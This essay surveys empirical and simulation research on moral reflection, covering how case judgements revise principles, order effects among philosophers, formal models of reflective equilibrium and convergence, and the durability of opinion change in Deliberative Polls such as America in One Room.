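If a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, a person can restore consistency by giving up either one. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied the principle that, in matters of life and death, you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with this principle, but almost nobody thinks a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others.

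Horne and colleagues had some participants judge the transplant case and others judge an unrelated story. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to reproduce the same rating later. About six hours afterwards, 67 of the 195 participants returned to rate it again. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later.

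The participants might have repeated their lower rating just to be consistent. In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues therefore waited six hours before asking some people about the principle for the first time. They report the probability that a random person from the control group rated the principle higher than a random person who had read the transplant case. This would be 50% if the case had no effect.

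| When people rated the principle | Chance that the control group's rating was higher |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 82% |
| Six hours later, having also rated it immediately | 80% |
| Six hours later, for the first time | 67% |

The case still affected people who had not been asked earlier, so the desire to repeat an answer can't be the whole explanation. That desire may be part of it, because the effect looks smaller in this group. It is hard to be sure, because the last figure comes from two groups of only 26 or 27 people each.

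It is also possible that people didn't change their moral views. Someone who agrees that we should do "whatever means necessary" may be thinking of breaking down a door or stealing a boat, and only be reminded by reading the transplant case that the phrase covers killing an innocent person. Horne and colleagues think that most people would have had acts like killing in mind already, but acknowledge that some may not have. Those people would have learned what the sentence implied and kept the view they already had.

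Horne and colleagues measured only whether people gave up the principle. In Schoenegger and Grodeck's *Concrete Over Abstract* (2022), 543 participants endorsed principles in population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They also judged particular cases. When a principle and a judgement conflicted, participants could withdraw the principle, revise the judgement, or leave the conflict unresolved.

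When a moral principle conflicted with their judgement about a case, participants were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle than to change the judgement. For example, someone who endorses the principle that more total well-being is always better has to prefer 20,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, to 1,000 people with a well-being of 10 each, because the totals are 20,000 and 10,000. If they find this unacceptable, they can give up the principle or accept that the larger population is better.

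In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with gambles, people instead changed their choices more often than they dropped the axiom. This may be because few people care much which of two similar gambles they get, whereas they can hold a judgement about a moral case more firmly than any principle that conflicts with it. The transplant judgement, for example, crossed the midpoint less often than any other in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. Participants in the population ethics experiment had also probably never thought about some of the principles before, which would have made it easier to withdraw one.

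If people usually revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, the order in which they see the two could affect the views they end up with. Schoenegger and Grodeck tested this by showing some people the cases before the principles. These people were less likely to endorse either of the two utilitarian principles in the experiment, but the order made no significant difference to endorsement of the other principles. Some of the gap may have closed later, when people who had started with the principles saw the cases and withdrew their support.

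### Order effects among philosophers

Philosophers spend years comparing cases and principles, so their judgements might be more stable than other people's. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements less. The study used several kinds of case, including the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which someone diverts the trolley onto a track with one person on it.

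The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected academics in other fields. People who saw the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad, and the order mainly affected how they judged the switch. A desire for consistency could explain this. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to push one man to his death to save five has a reason to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. Someone who first approves of diverting the trolley will probably still recoil from pushing the man, and conclude that the two cases are different.

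The order of the cases also influenced which principles people accepted afterwards. Among philosophers, it affected support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. People who treat the two dilemmas differently need a principle like this to justify the difference. So a philosopher could hold judgements and a principle that fit together well, but would have held a different set if the cases had come in the other order. The evidence that order affects principles is less consistent than the evidence that it affects judgements about the cases. Order did not affect philosophers' support for a principle distinguishing actions from omissions. Among other academics, it affected support for that principle but not for the other two tested.

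Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether the order in which moral dilemmas are presented affects philosophers' judgements less when they have time to think or are experts on the topic. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on the dilemmas used in the study.

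Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether wording made a difference. A disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between two programmes:

* One saves 200 people for certain.
* The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody.

When 600 people are at risk, saving 200 is the same as letting 400 die. But people tend to prefer a programme with a certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and a gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible to this as everyone else, even when researchers had asked them to think about different ways of describing the case.

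Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by the order of the questions. This weakens an objection from some philosophers that these experiments do not give both groups the same task, since a philosopher who has known the trolley problem for decades may be reporting a position worked out long ago, while other people react to the story for the first time. If that were the explanation, philosophers with stable opinions should be less sensitive to order. The finding also makes it harder to recognise a fixed point by introspection, because people can sincerely report a settled view that would have been different if they had answered another question first.

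Tobia et al. argue that defenders of philosophical expertise must show that philosophers' intuitions are different from other people's and better. In their 2013 experiments, philosophers' judgements about an act depended on whether they imagined themselves or someone else doing it. The effect was about as large as in other people but went in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' intuitions were different but no less biased.

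A more promising defence is that fifteen seconds of thought is nothing like philosophical work, which can take months and involves answering other people's objections. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also judged each case only once, so they could not go back to the first case after seeing the second. Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi's participants became more consistent when they could. Researchers could combine the two designs by showing people the cases in different orders, letting everyone reconsider them side by side, and asking again some weeks later. If people who saw the cases in different orders still disagreed, this would be much stronger evidence of path dependence in moral reflection than any of these experiments provides.

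## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Experiments on moral reflection usually stop after two or three rounds, but a computer can repeat a revision procedure until nothing changes. Such simulations show what follows from a particular description of reflection. They involve no observations of people, so their results apply to real people only as far as the description fits them. They are useful for working out which features of reflection would make a person's views settle, and which would let them cycle or end up different from other people's.

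### Scoring a set of views

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the informal idea of reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a fixed list of arguments, which determine what follows from what. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences they accept and the negations they accept, and they can have no view on the rest. The person's *theory*, T, is a set of principles from the same list of sentences. The theory has to be consistent. The commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can still lead to a contradiction through the arguments.

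Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

* *Account* is how well the theory matches the commitments.
* *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies with how few principles.
* *Faithfulness* is how far the person has kept the commitments they started with.

The *achievement function* combines them into one score, using weights that add up to 1:

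Z = α(A) × account + α(S) × systematicity + α(F) × faithfulness

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a kind of error rate. For account, the theory gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence it implies that the person has no view about. x is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. New commitments don't affect this score. For systematicity, x is the number of principles after the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1 on systematicity, even if it implies little else.

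The person first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with their current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything, reaching a fixed point. The fixed point is also a *full equilibrium* if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

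### Four sentences about trolleys

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from a reconstruction of an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In paraphrase, they are:

* **Judge:** A judge must not have an innocent person executed, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
* **Switch:** A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman and not five.
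* **Footbridge:** A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
* **Principle:** You must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Principle implies Judge and Footbridge but contradicts Switch. The person starts out accepting Judge, Switch and Footbridge, and has no view on Principle. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. These are the scores of the leading options at each step, worked out from the formulas:

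| Step | Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Principle alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| | Judge, Switch and Footbridge as three principles | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| | Judge and Switch as two principles | 0.894 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 2. Commitments | Accept Principle, reverse Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| | Accept Principle, have no view on Switch | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
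| | Accept Principle, keep Switch | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |

In the first step, Principle gets a penalty of 1 for contradicting Switch and 0.3 because the person has no view on Principle itself. The total is 1.3 out of 4, so its score for account is 1 − 0.325², or 0.894. The three separate judgements match the commitments better but form a less systematic theory, so the model selects Principle.

In the second step, the person gives up Switch, because agreeing with the theory counts for more than keeping an initial judgement. They now think the bystander must not divert the trolley. Nothing changes in the third and fourth steps, and they have reached a full equilibrium.

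The verdict depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a second person starts with the same judgements and arguments but gives account a weight of 0.80 and the other two measures 0.10 each. The three separate judgements then score 0.971 and Principle scores 0.916, so this person keeps Switch, rejects Principle, and stops there. The two people disagree about the bystander because the first cares more about having a simple theory.

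### Why the process cannot cycle

A person in this model always reaches a fixed point. They change their theory or commitments only when the change raises Z, so they can never return to an earlier state, which would have a lower score. They also can't keep finding new states forever, because there are finitely many. With four sentences, each of which they can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sets of commitments and at most 81 theories, so there are at most 6,561 combinations.

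The proof depends on how the model handles ties. If the current option is among those with the highest score, the person keeps it. Otherwise they choose at random among the best options. Without the rule about keeping the current option, someone could move between equally good states for ever. The random choice means that the same person can reach different end states. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, two rival principles would systematise the initial commitments equally well, and a random choice decides which one the person ends up with.

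The proof also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is the best state available. At each step the person changes either the theory or the commitments, so they can get stuck where only changing both at once would help. In Beisbart and colleagues' 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

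### What happens when the score changes

The argument against cycles assumes that the person uses the same score throughout. Suppose instead that the person in the trolley example sometimes cares more about fitting their judgements to their theory, and sometimes more about staying true to what they first thought. After the person settles, the weights of account and faithfulness swap, so account counts for 0.10 and faithfulness for 0.55.

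Under the new weights, the person's position scores 0.966. Accepting Switch again, while still accepting Principle, raises the score to 0.994, so they do. When the original weights return, this new position scores only 0.966, and giving up Switch again raises the score to 0.994. If the weights keep alternating, the person's verdict on the bystander alternates too. Their position then cycles over time, even though every change was an improvement by the standards they had when they made it.

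Changes in the arguments can produce path dependence. Suppose that, after giving up Switch, the person decides that diverting a trolley doesn't count as killing in the sense that Principle forbids. Principle now implies nothing about Switch, so they no longer have their original reason for giving it up. Yet under the original weights, they make "the bystander must not divert the trolley" a second principle instead of returning to their first judgement, because the gain in account outweighs the loss in systematicity. Someone with the same starting judgements and weights who had never accepted the argument against Switch would have kept it and added Principle. The two people now accept the same arguments but disagree about Switch, because one of them once accepted an argument that both now reject.

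If people only add arguments and the list of sentences is finite, they will eventually run out of arguments to add, and the proof applies from then on. It doesn't apply if they also forget or reject arguments, or keep thinking of new sentences. With an unlimited supply of sentences, a person's score could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts without their views ever settling, which would be drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reflective equilibrium need not be stable, because new elements in our thinking may lead us to modify it.

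Random variation also breaks the guarantee. People often answer the same moral question differently a week later, and someone who sometimes moves to a lower-scoring position by accident can return to one they had left. So the proof shows that reflection would settle if people applied fixed standards to a fixed set of considerations without error. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

### Whether different people reach the same equilibrium

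People might not come to agree even if their standards were perfectly stable. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak as an account of justification, because people could follow the method faultlessly from different starting points and reach very different views. Philosophers call this the *no-convergence objection*, and versions of it go back to Peter Singer's reply to Rawls in 1974. Some critics think the method preserves people's initial differences, and others think it can create new ones.

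Freivogel tested the objection by running Beisbart and colleagues' model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each involving seven sentences. He gave each set two random collections of starting commitments, for 26,000 set-ups in total, and used the same weights as in the trolley example. He had chosen these weights because they often led to full equilibria.

* 13,621 set-ups (52%) reached at least one full equilibrium.
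* 10,440 of these (77%) reached only one.
* In 2,444 pairs, both sets of starting commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of these pairs (27%), it was the same one.

The 77% figure means that even one person with fixed weights and arguments can often reach several full equilibria, depending on how they break ties. The other 48% of set-ups ended at fixed points that were not full equilibria. Freivogel leaves these out because people in such positions could still improve their views, so their disagreements are no objection to the method at its best. That is reasonable for judging an account of justification, but these fixed points also matter for predicting where reflection would lead.

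*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares the original model with three variants. Overall, a rather low share of the fixed points were full equilibria. In two of the variants, simulated agents change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how Goodman described the process. These agents reached the highest-scoring state less often as the number of sentences grew.

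### Why agreement still rises

The 27% counts only perfect agreement, so Freivogel also measured whether people moved closer together. He called two people's commitments compatible if they could all be true at once. Only 7% of pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31% at equilibrium. But a pair counts as incompatible if either person contradicts themselves, and random starting commitments often contain contradictions. Some of the increase therefore comes from people removing contradictions from their own views rather than moving towards each other.

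Freivogel's other measure doesn't have this problem. It goes through the sentences one by one and is 1 if two people have identical views and 0 if they contradict each other on everything. The average rose from 0.46 to 0.57, a modest but real increase. He suggests that systematicity is responsible. Few theories imply a lot with few principles, so people who want a systematic theory have to choose from the same short list. He repeated the simulations with other weights:

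| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Compatible: before → after | Similarity: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 |

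Agreement is highest where systematicity has the most weight and lowest where it has the least, as Freivogel's explanation predicts. But the last row also has by far the most weight on faithfulness, which keeps people close to their different starting points. In the first three rows, where faithfulness stays at 0.10, lowering systematicity from 0.35 to 0.20 didn't make people less likely to reach the same equilibrium. So people's willingness to abandon their initial judgements may matter as much as their preference for simple theories.

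The agreement also depends on the two simulated people in each pair accepting the same arguments, using the same weights and measuring simplicity in the same way. As the trolley example shows, different weights alone can lead two people who started with the same judgements to different conclusions.

Freivogel then examined the extreme version of the objection, that reflection could justify anything. For 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible collections of starting commitments. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among these. So reflection eliminates most combinations of views, but no particular view. In all 30 cases, every sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation. Someone asking whether the bystander may divert the trolley would learn which views go together with each answer, but not which answer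 to give.

Freivogel also notes that a realistic application could easily involve more than a hundred sentences rather than seven, with far more opportunities for ties. He expects people to reach the same equilibrium even less often there.

### Considering one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which people meet cases one by one. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A person's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

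Suppose two people have the central case YYYN and a tolerance of one feature in four, and both feel that they should accept NYYY. It differs from YYYN in two features, so they have to change something. One moves the central case to NYYN and the other to YYYY. The changes are equally small, and both allow them to accept NYYY. Next they meet NYNN, about which neither has an intuition. It is one feature away from NYYN but three away from YYYY, so the first person accepts it and the second rejects it. In this model people never reopen a case they have classified, so the disagreement is permanent.

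Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that everyone in it reaches an equilibrium. People consider each case at most twice, and by the second time they have lost any intuition about it. Without this rule, some would keep reclassifying the same cases forever, because no principle could satisfy all their intuitions. The simulations are therefore not evidence that individual reflection settles.

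In these models, people who settle can easily end up at different equilibria. In groups of ten with different initial principles, almost everyone reached a different equilibrium. People who started with the same principle diverged less. They still diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to make a different choice. Shared equilibria were common only when people had the same initial principle, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination implausible in real life.

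They also tried giving everyone's intuitions a common basis, so that people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This made agreement more likely when people had few intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when they had many.

Freivogel's results look more favourable. If 27% of pairs agree and all equilibria are equally popular, a group of ten might end up with only about four different equilibria between them. But the 27% leaves out the many set-ups that reached no full equilibrium or more than one. Freivogel's rules also favour agreement more than Baumgaertner and Lassiter's do. His simulated people see all the sentences at once, can revise any judgement, and look for theories that imply a lot with few principles, whereas theirs see one case at a time and can't go back.

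Real reflection probably lies somewhere in between. Philosophers keep thinking of new cases, and the order in which they see cases affects their judgements, as in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model. But people also revise earlier judgements when they can compare them, which might undo some of the divergence. It might also bring back the endless reclassifying that the ban on reopening cases was meant to prevent.

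### The pluralist reply

Kelly and McGrath suggested that people might have to start only from judgements they are justified in holding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results give reason to doubt that this would be enough. In their simulations, people who started with the same principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could still diverge because they resolved conflicts differently.

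The other way to answer the objection is to accept that people will diverge and deny that this is a defect. Pluralists such as Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer think that more than one equilibrium can be justified. Michael DePaul expected reflection to lead to "a small number of alternative moral views with significant differences". Freivogel thinks that his simulations support this position, since they reach many fewer equilibria than there are starting points.

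Pluralism is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of what justifies one person's views. Two people who began with different judgements and weighed them sensibly may both be entitled to their conclusions. Pluralism is less help to anyone who wants reflection to resolve a disagreement, or who hopes, as Yudkowsky does in his proposal, to find out what people's idealized wishes have in common. If 22 equilibria between them contain every sentence and its negation, no sentence is common to them all.

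People may not need to agree on everything, though. After *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral worldviews accept the same political conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes work by Richard Lohse, who has used Beisbart and colleagues' model to look for conditions under which such a consensus is possible or likely.

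Pluralists can also reply that reflection shouldn't stop when a person's own views fit together. T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman emphasise that learning that others disagree can be a reason to think again. In Freivogel's simulations and in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, people reflect without learning what anyone else has concluded. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who told each other their principles and verdicts would agree much faster, as judges keep their rulings consistent by following precedent. Freivogel leaves open whether contact would produce more consensus or more polarisation.

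## Opinion change in Deliberative Polls and what remains later

The simulated people in the previous section reflect without hearing from one another. In a Deliberative Poll, real people who disagree spend a weekend discussing policies, and researchers record how their opinions change. The results give evidence on whether discussion brings people's opinions closer together. Some polls included surveys months later, which give evidence on how long the effects last.

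### How a Deliberative Poll works

The organisers recruit a random sample of the population and ask for their opinions on a set of proposals. They then send the participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with differing political views has checked for balance. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator and question panels of experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they fill in the same questionnaire in private. A control group answers the questionnaires at about the same times but gets no briefing and does not join the discussions.

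The organisers of Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random and don't ask them to reach agreement. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as finding out what people would conclude about an issue if they could study it properly and discuss it with others who disagree. The method is therefore a modest attempt to idealise public opinion. Discussion seems essential, because in earlier polls that tested parts of the method separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

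For "America in One Room", 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas in September 2019, and 523 completed the event. The control group had 844 people. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarized. On each of the 26, at least 15% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most of the other people who took a position were on the same side as their own party's extreme.

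Over the weekend, the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) gives some examples:

| Proposal | Supporters among | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees in the US | Republicans | 66% | 34% |
| Federal minimum wage of $15 | Democrats | 83% | 59% |
| Use taxes to cut greenhouse gas emissions | Republicans | 33% | 44% |
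| Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement) | Democrats | 66% | 88% |

People also felt warmer towards the other party. On a 100-point scale, Republicans with the strongest policy views raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, and Democrats with the strongest policy views raised their average rating of Republicans from 8 to 24.

Choosing the proposals on which the parties were furthest apart could exaggerate how much they converged, since some of the initial distance may have been due to chance. But the control group's opinions hardly changed, so this can't explain much of the convergence. A smaller problem is that the 2021 article also counts an issue as depolarized if both parties end up on the same side, even if the distance between their averages has grown.

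### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table below shows the participants' average scores. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the share of the weekend's change that remained in July 2020.

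| | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

By the follow-up, the two largest shifts, on immigration and foreign policy, had mostly disappeared. Participants were still slightly to the left of where they had started, but Fishkin and colleagues found that this lasting effect seemed to disappear once they accounted for changes in the control group. Health care looks like an exception, but the original change was small, and the pandemic, which began before the follow-up, may have changed opinions about health care whether or not people had attended the event in Dallas.

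The overall score understates how much opinions changed during the weekend, because a move to the right on the economy partly cancelled out moves to the left on everything else. Conservatives also tended to move left and liberals to move right. By July, both groups' views had moved considerably back toward where they started, and so had people's feelings about the other party.

Fishkin and colleagues asked about policies only three times, and not at all between the last day of the event and the following July. We therefore don't know whether opinions reverted within a week or only as the election approached, or whether they later settled.

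### A lasting difference in votes

Participants differed from the control group much more in how they intended to vote than in their policy views. In October 2020, a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants (59.5% to 31.3%) and by 4 points in the control group (44.6% to 40.8%).

The groups had similar demographics and party loyalties from the start, even though participants had to give up a weekend and travel to Dallas while controls only had to answer questions. They stayed similar as people dropped out of the later surveys. Fishkin and colleagues also used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their initial characteristics, including their opinions of Trump and Biden. It predicted participants' votes well, except for those who started with policy scores between 3 and 5. These people, especially those without a college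 degree, supported Biden more than the model predicted. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because participants and controls with similar initial policy scores judged the government's response to it similarly.

Fishkin and colleagues' explanation is that the weekend made participants more interested in politics. Participants later followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to believe that their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each chamber of Congress. They had not improved on this by the end of the weekend, so they must have learnt it afterwards.

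This explains turnout better than vote choice. All three signs of interest helped to explain participants' greater intention to vote, but none significantly explained their intention to vote for Biden. Their move to the left over the weekend did, but it raised the probability of voting for him by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people with middling policy scores. Participants' support for Biden was 15 points higher than the control group's, so most of the difference remains unexplained. When Fishkin and colleagues used people's reports of how they had voted instead of their intentions, following the campaign did help to explain votes for Biden. The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both a person's interest in the campaign and their vote, which is hard to guarantee.

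### What the reversion could mean

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a Deliberative Poll serves its purpose even if opinions later revert, because it is meant to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources.

This is a good defence of the polls as a way of consulting the public. A jury's verdict is no worse if the jurors would struggle to remember the evidence a year later. But it assumes that people's views when they left Dallas were better considered than their views the following July, and whether they were depends on why people changed back.

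If people forgot the arguments, their opinion at the end of the weekend may still have been the better one, and a reminder should bring it back. If they gave in to renewed pressure from their own side, the weekend opinion is arguably still the considered one, since they formed it after hearing both sides. But ten months of news at home may also have given them good reasons to reconsider. A third possibility is that the weekend opinion had never settled. The coherence shifts in Simon and colleagues' experiments largely disappeared within a week, without any election campaign to undo them. People in Dallas may have been responding to a friendly group and an unusual setting. If so, their opinions at the end were not obviously better considered than their earlier ones.

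The data don't show which of these explanations is right. The return of hostile feelings towards the other party fits renewed partisan pressure, but it would also happen if the effect of a pleasant weekend had worn off. Participants' growing knowledge of Congress shows that they were still learning about politics, but not whether they remembered the arguments.

Participants' votes may indicate which opinions they took more seriously. Their policy scores were more closely connected to their votes than the control group's, and this difference was greatest for the scores from July 2020. So they seem to have voted more on the basis of the views they had returned to by July than those they held when they left Dallas. But the difference between the surveys was fairly small, and the July survey was also the closest to the election.

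A better test would be to bring the same people back for a second weekend, in a different group with a different moderator. If they reached the same opinions again, those opinions would be hard to dismiss as the product of one group's atmosphere. None of the polls described here did this. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports on more than 400 young people who deliberated in July 2024 and answered two follow-up surveys, but they did not deliberate again.

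People's views might never settle, even if a second weekend had the same effect as the first. Suppose someone starts at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each weekend of deliberation moves them halfway to 40, and the following months of ordinary life take them two thirds of the way back to 70.

| | First time | Second time | Third time | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the weekend | 55 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 52 |
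| After the following months | 65 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64 |

Uninterrupted deliberation would bring this person's views to a fixed point, and so would uninterrupted ordinary life, but alternating between the two produces a cycle. To say what the person thinks on reflection, we would have to decide how much of ordinary life counts as reflection.

### A follow-up after three months

Opinions lasted better in a later poll about voting and elections. A national sample of registered voters met online in June 2023 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Results of America in One Room*). About three months later, researchers surveyed the roughly 500 participants and a control group again (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *America in One Room*).

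| Position | Held by | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights after release from prison | everyone | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Restore voting rights after release from prison | Republicans | 35% | 57% | 48% |
| Allow online voter registration | Republicans | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Don't let parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | everyone | 49% | 72% | 59% |
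| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | everyone | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | everyone | 57% | 64% | 64% |

About half of the larger shifts remained after three months. Republican support for online registration rose by 18 points and was still 8 points above its starting level three months later. The share of Republicans who thought that more opportunities to register would mean more opportunities for fraud fell from 57% to 41%, then rose to 49%. Some of them may have changed their minds about registration because they worried less about fraud, then changed back when the worry returned.

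These figures probably overstate how long opinion changes last in general, because the study lists only some of the many proposals participants discussed: those on which the change was still significant after three months compared with the control group. The poll also doesn't show whether views about elections last longer than views about immigration, because its follow-up came after three months rather than ten, and opinions that had lasted until then could have faded later.

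Even lasting changes did not reliably bring the parties together:

| Position | Republicans, before → three months later | Democrats, before → three months later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 73% → 77% | 43% → 55% | 30 → 22 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 32% → 38% | 57% → 62% | 25 → 24 |
| Keep single-member districts | 60% → 53% | 37% → 27% | 23 → 26 |
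| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 72% → 81% | 80% → 93% | 8 → 12 |
| Have non-partisan chief electoral officers | 49% → 50% | 52% → 60% | 3 → 10 |

Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction on all five, but the gap clearly narrowed only on audits. With so few participants from each party, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the table shows why we need to measure persistence and agreement separately.

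### Discussions moderated by software

The 2023 participants talked by video on a platform that uses AI to help groups moderate themselves. The platform queues speakers, prompts people who have said little and intervenes when the language becomes uncivil. The group decides when it has covered a proposal well enough to move on.

An earlier America in One Room, on climate and energy, used the same platform in 2021. It had 962 participants in 104 small groups, and their opinions changed significantly compared with a control group on 22 of the 27 most polarized questions. Researchers surveyed both groups again a year later. These are the average scores of the people who answered all three surveys, from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable):

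| | Before | After | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 845 participants | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| 574 controls | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.29 |

Compared with the control group, participants had shifted 0.45 points toward climate action by the end of the event. A year later the difference was still 0.31 points, so about 70% of the effect remained. By then the participants were back almost exactly where they had started, but the control group had moved 0.32 points away from climate action. The Dallas participants, by contrast, had kept some of their change, but it was not clearly different from the change in their control group.

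This comparison is imperfect because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing climate policy may respond differently to a year of news than people who only agree to fill in a survey. But the result suggests that software can moderate discussions whose effects last. These polls can't show whether software does this better than a human moderator, because none of them randomly assigned groups to one or the other. Comparing the size of the changes doesn't answer the question either, because the 2021 poll covered a single topic on which most people moved the same way, whereas in Dallas movements in different directions partly cancelled out.

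### Whether discussion makes groups more alike

Discussion can also drive people further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In a working paper with the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that people within each group came to agree more, while the division between the two cities grew.

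Opinions can therefore converge within groups while diverging between them. Suppose that three people in Boulder start at 60, 70 and 80 on a scale and finish at 78, 80 and 82, while three people in Colorado Springs start at 20, 30 and 40 and finish at 18, 20 and 22. The members of each group are now closer together, but the distance between the two groups' averages has grown from 40 to 60.

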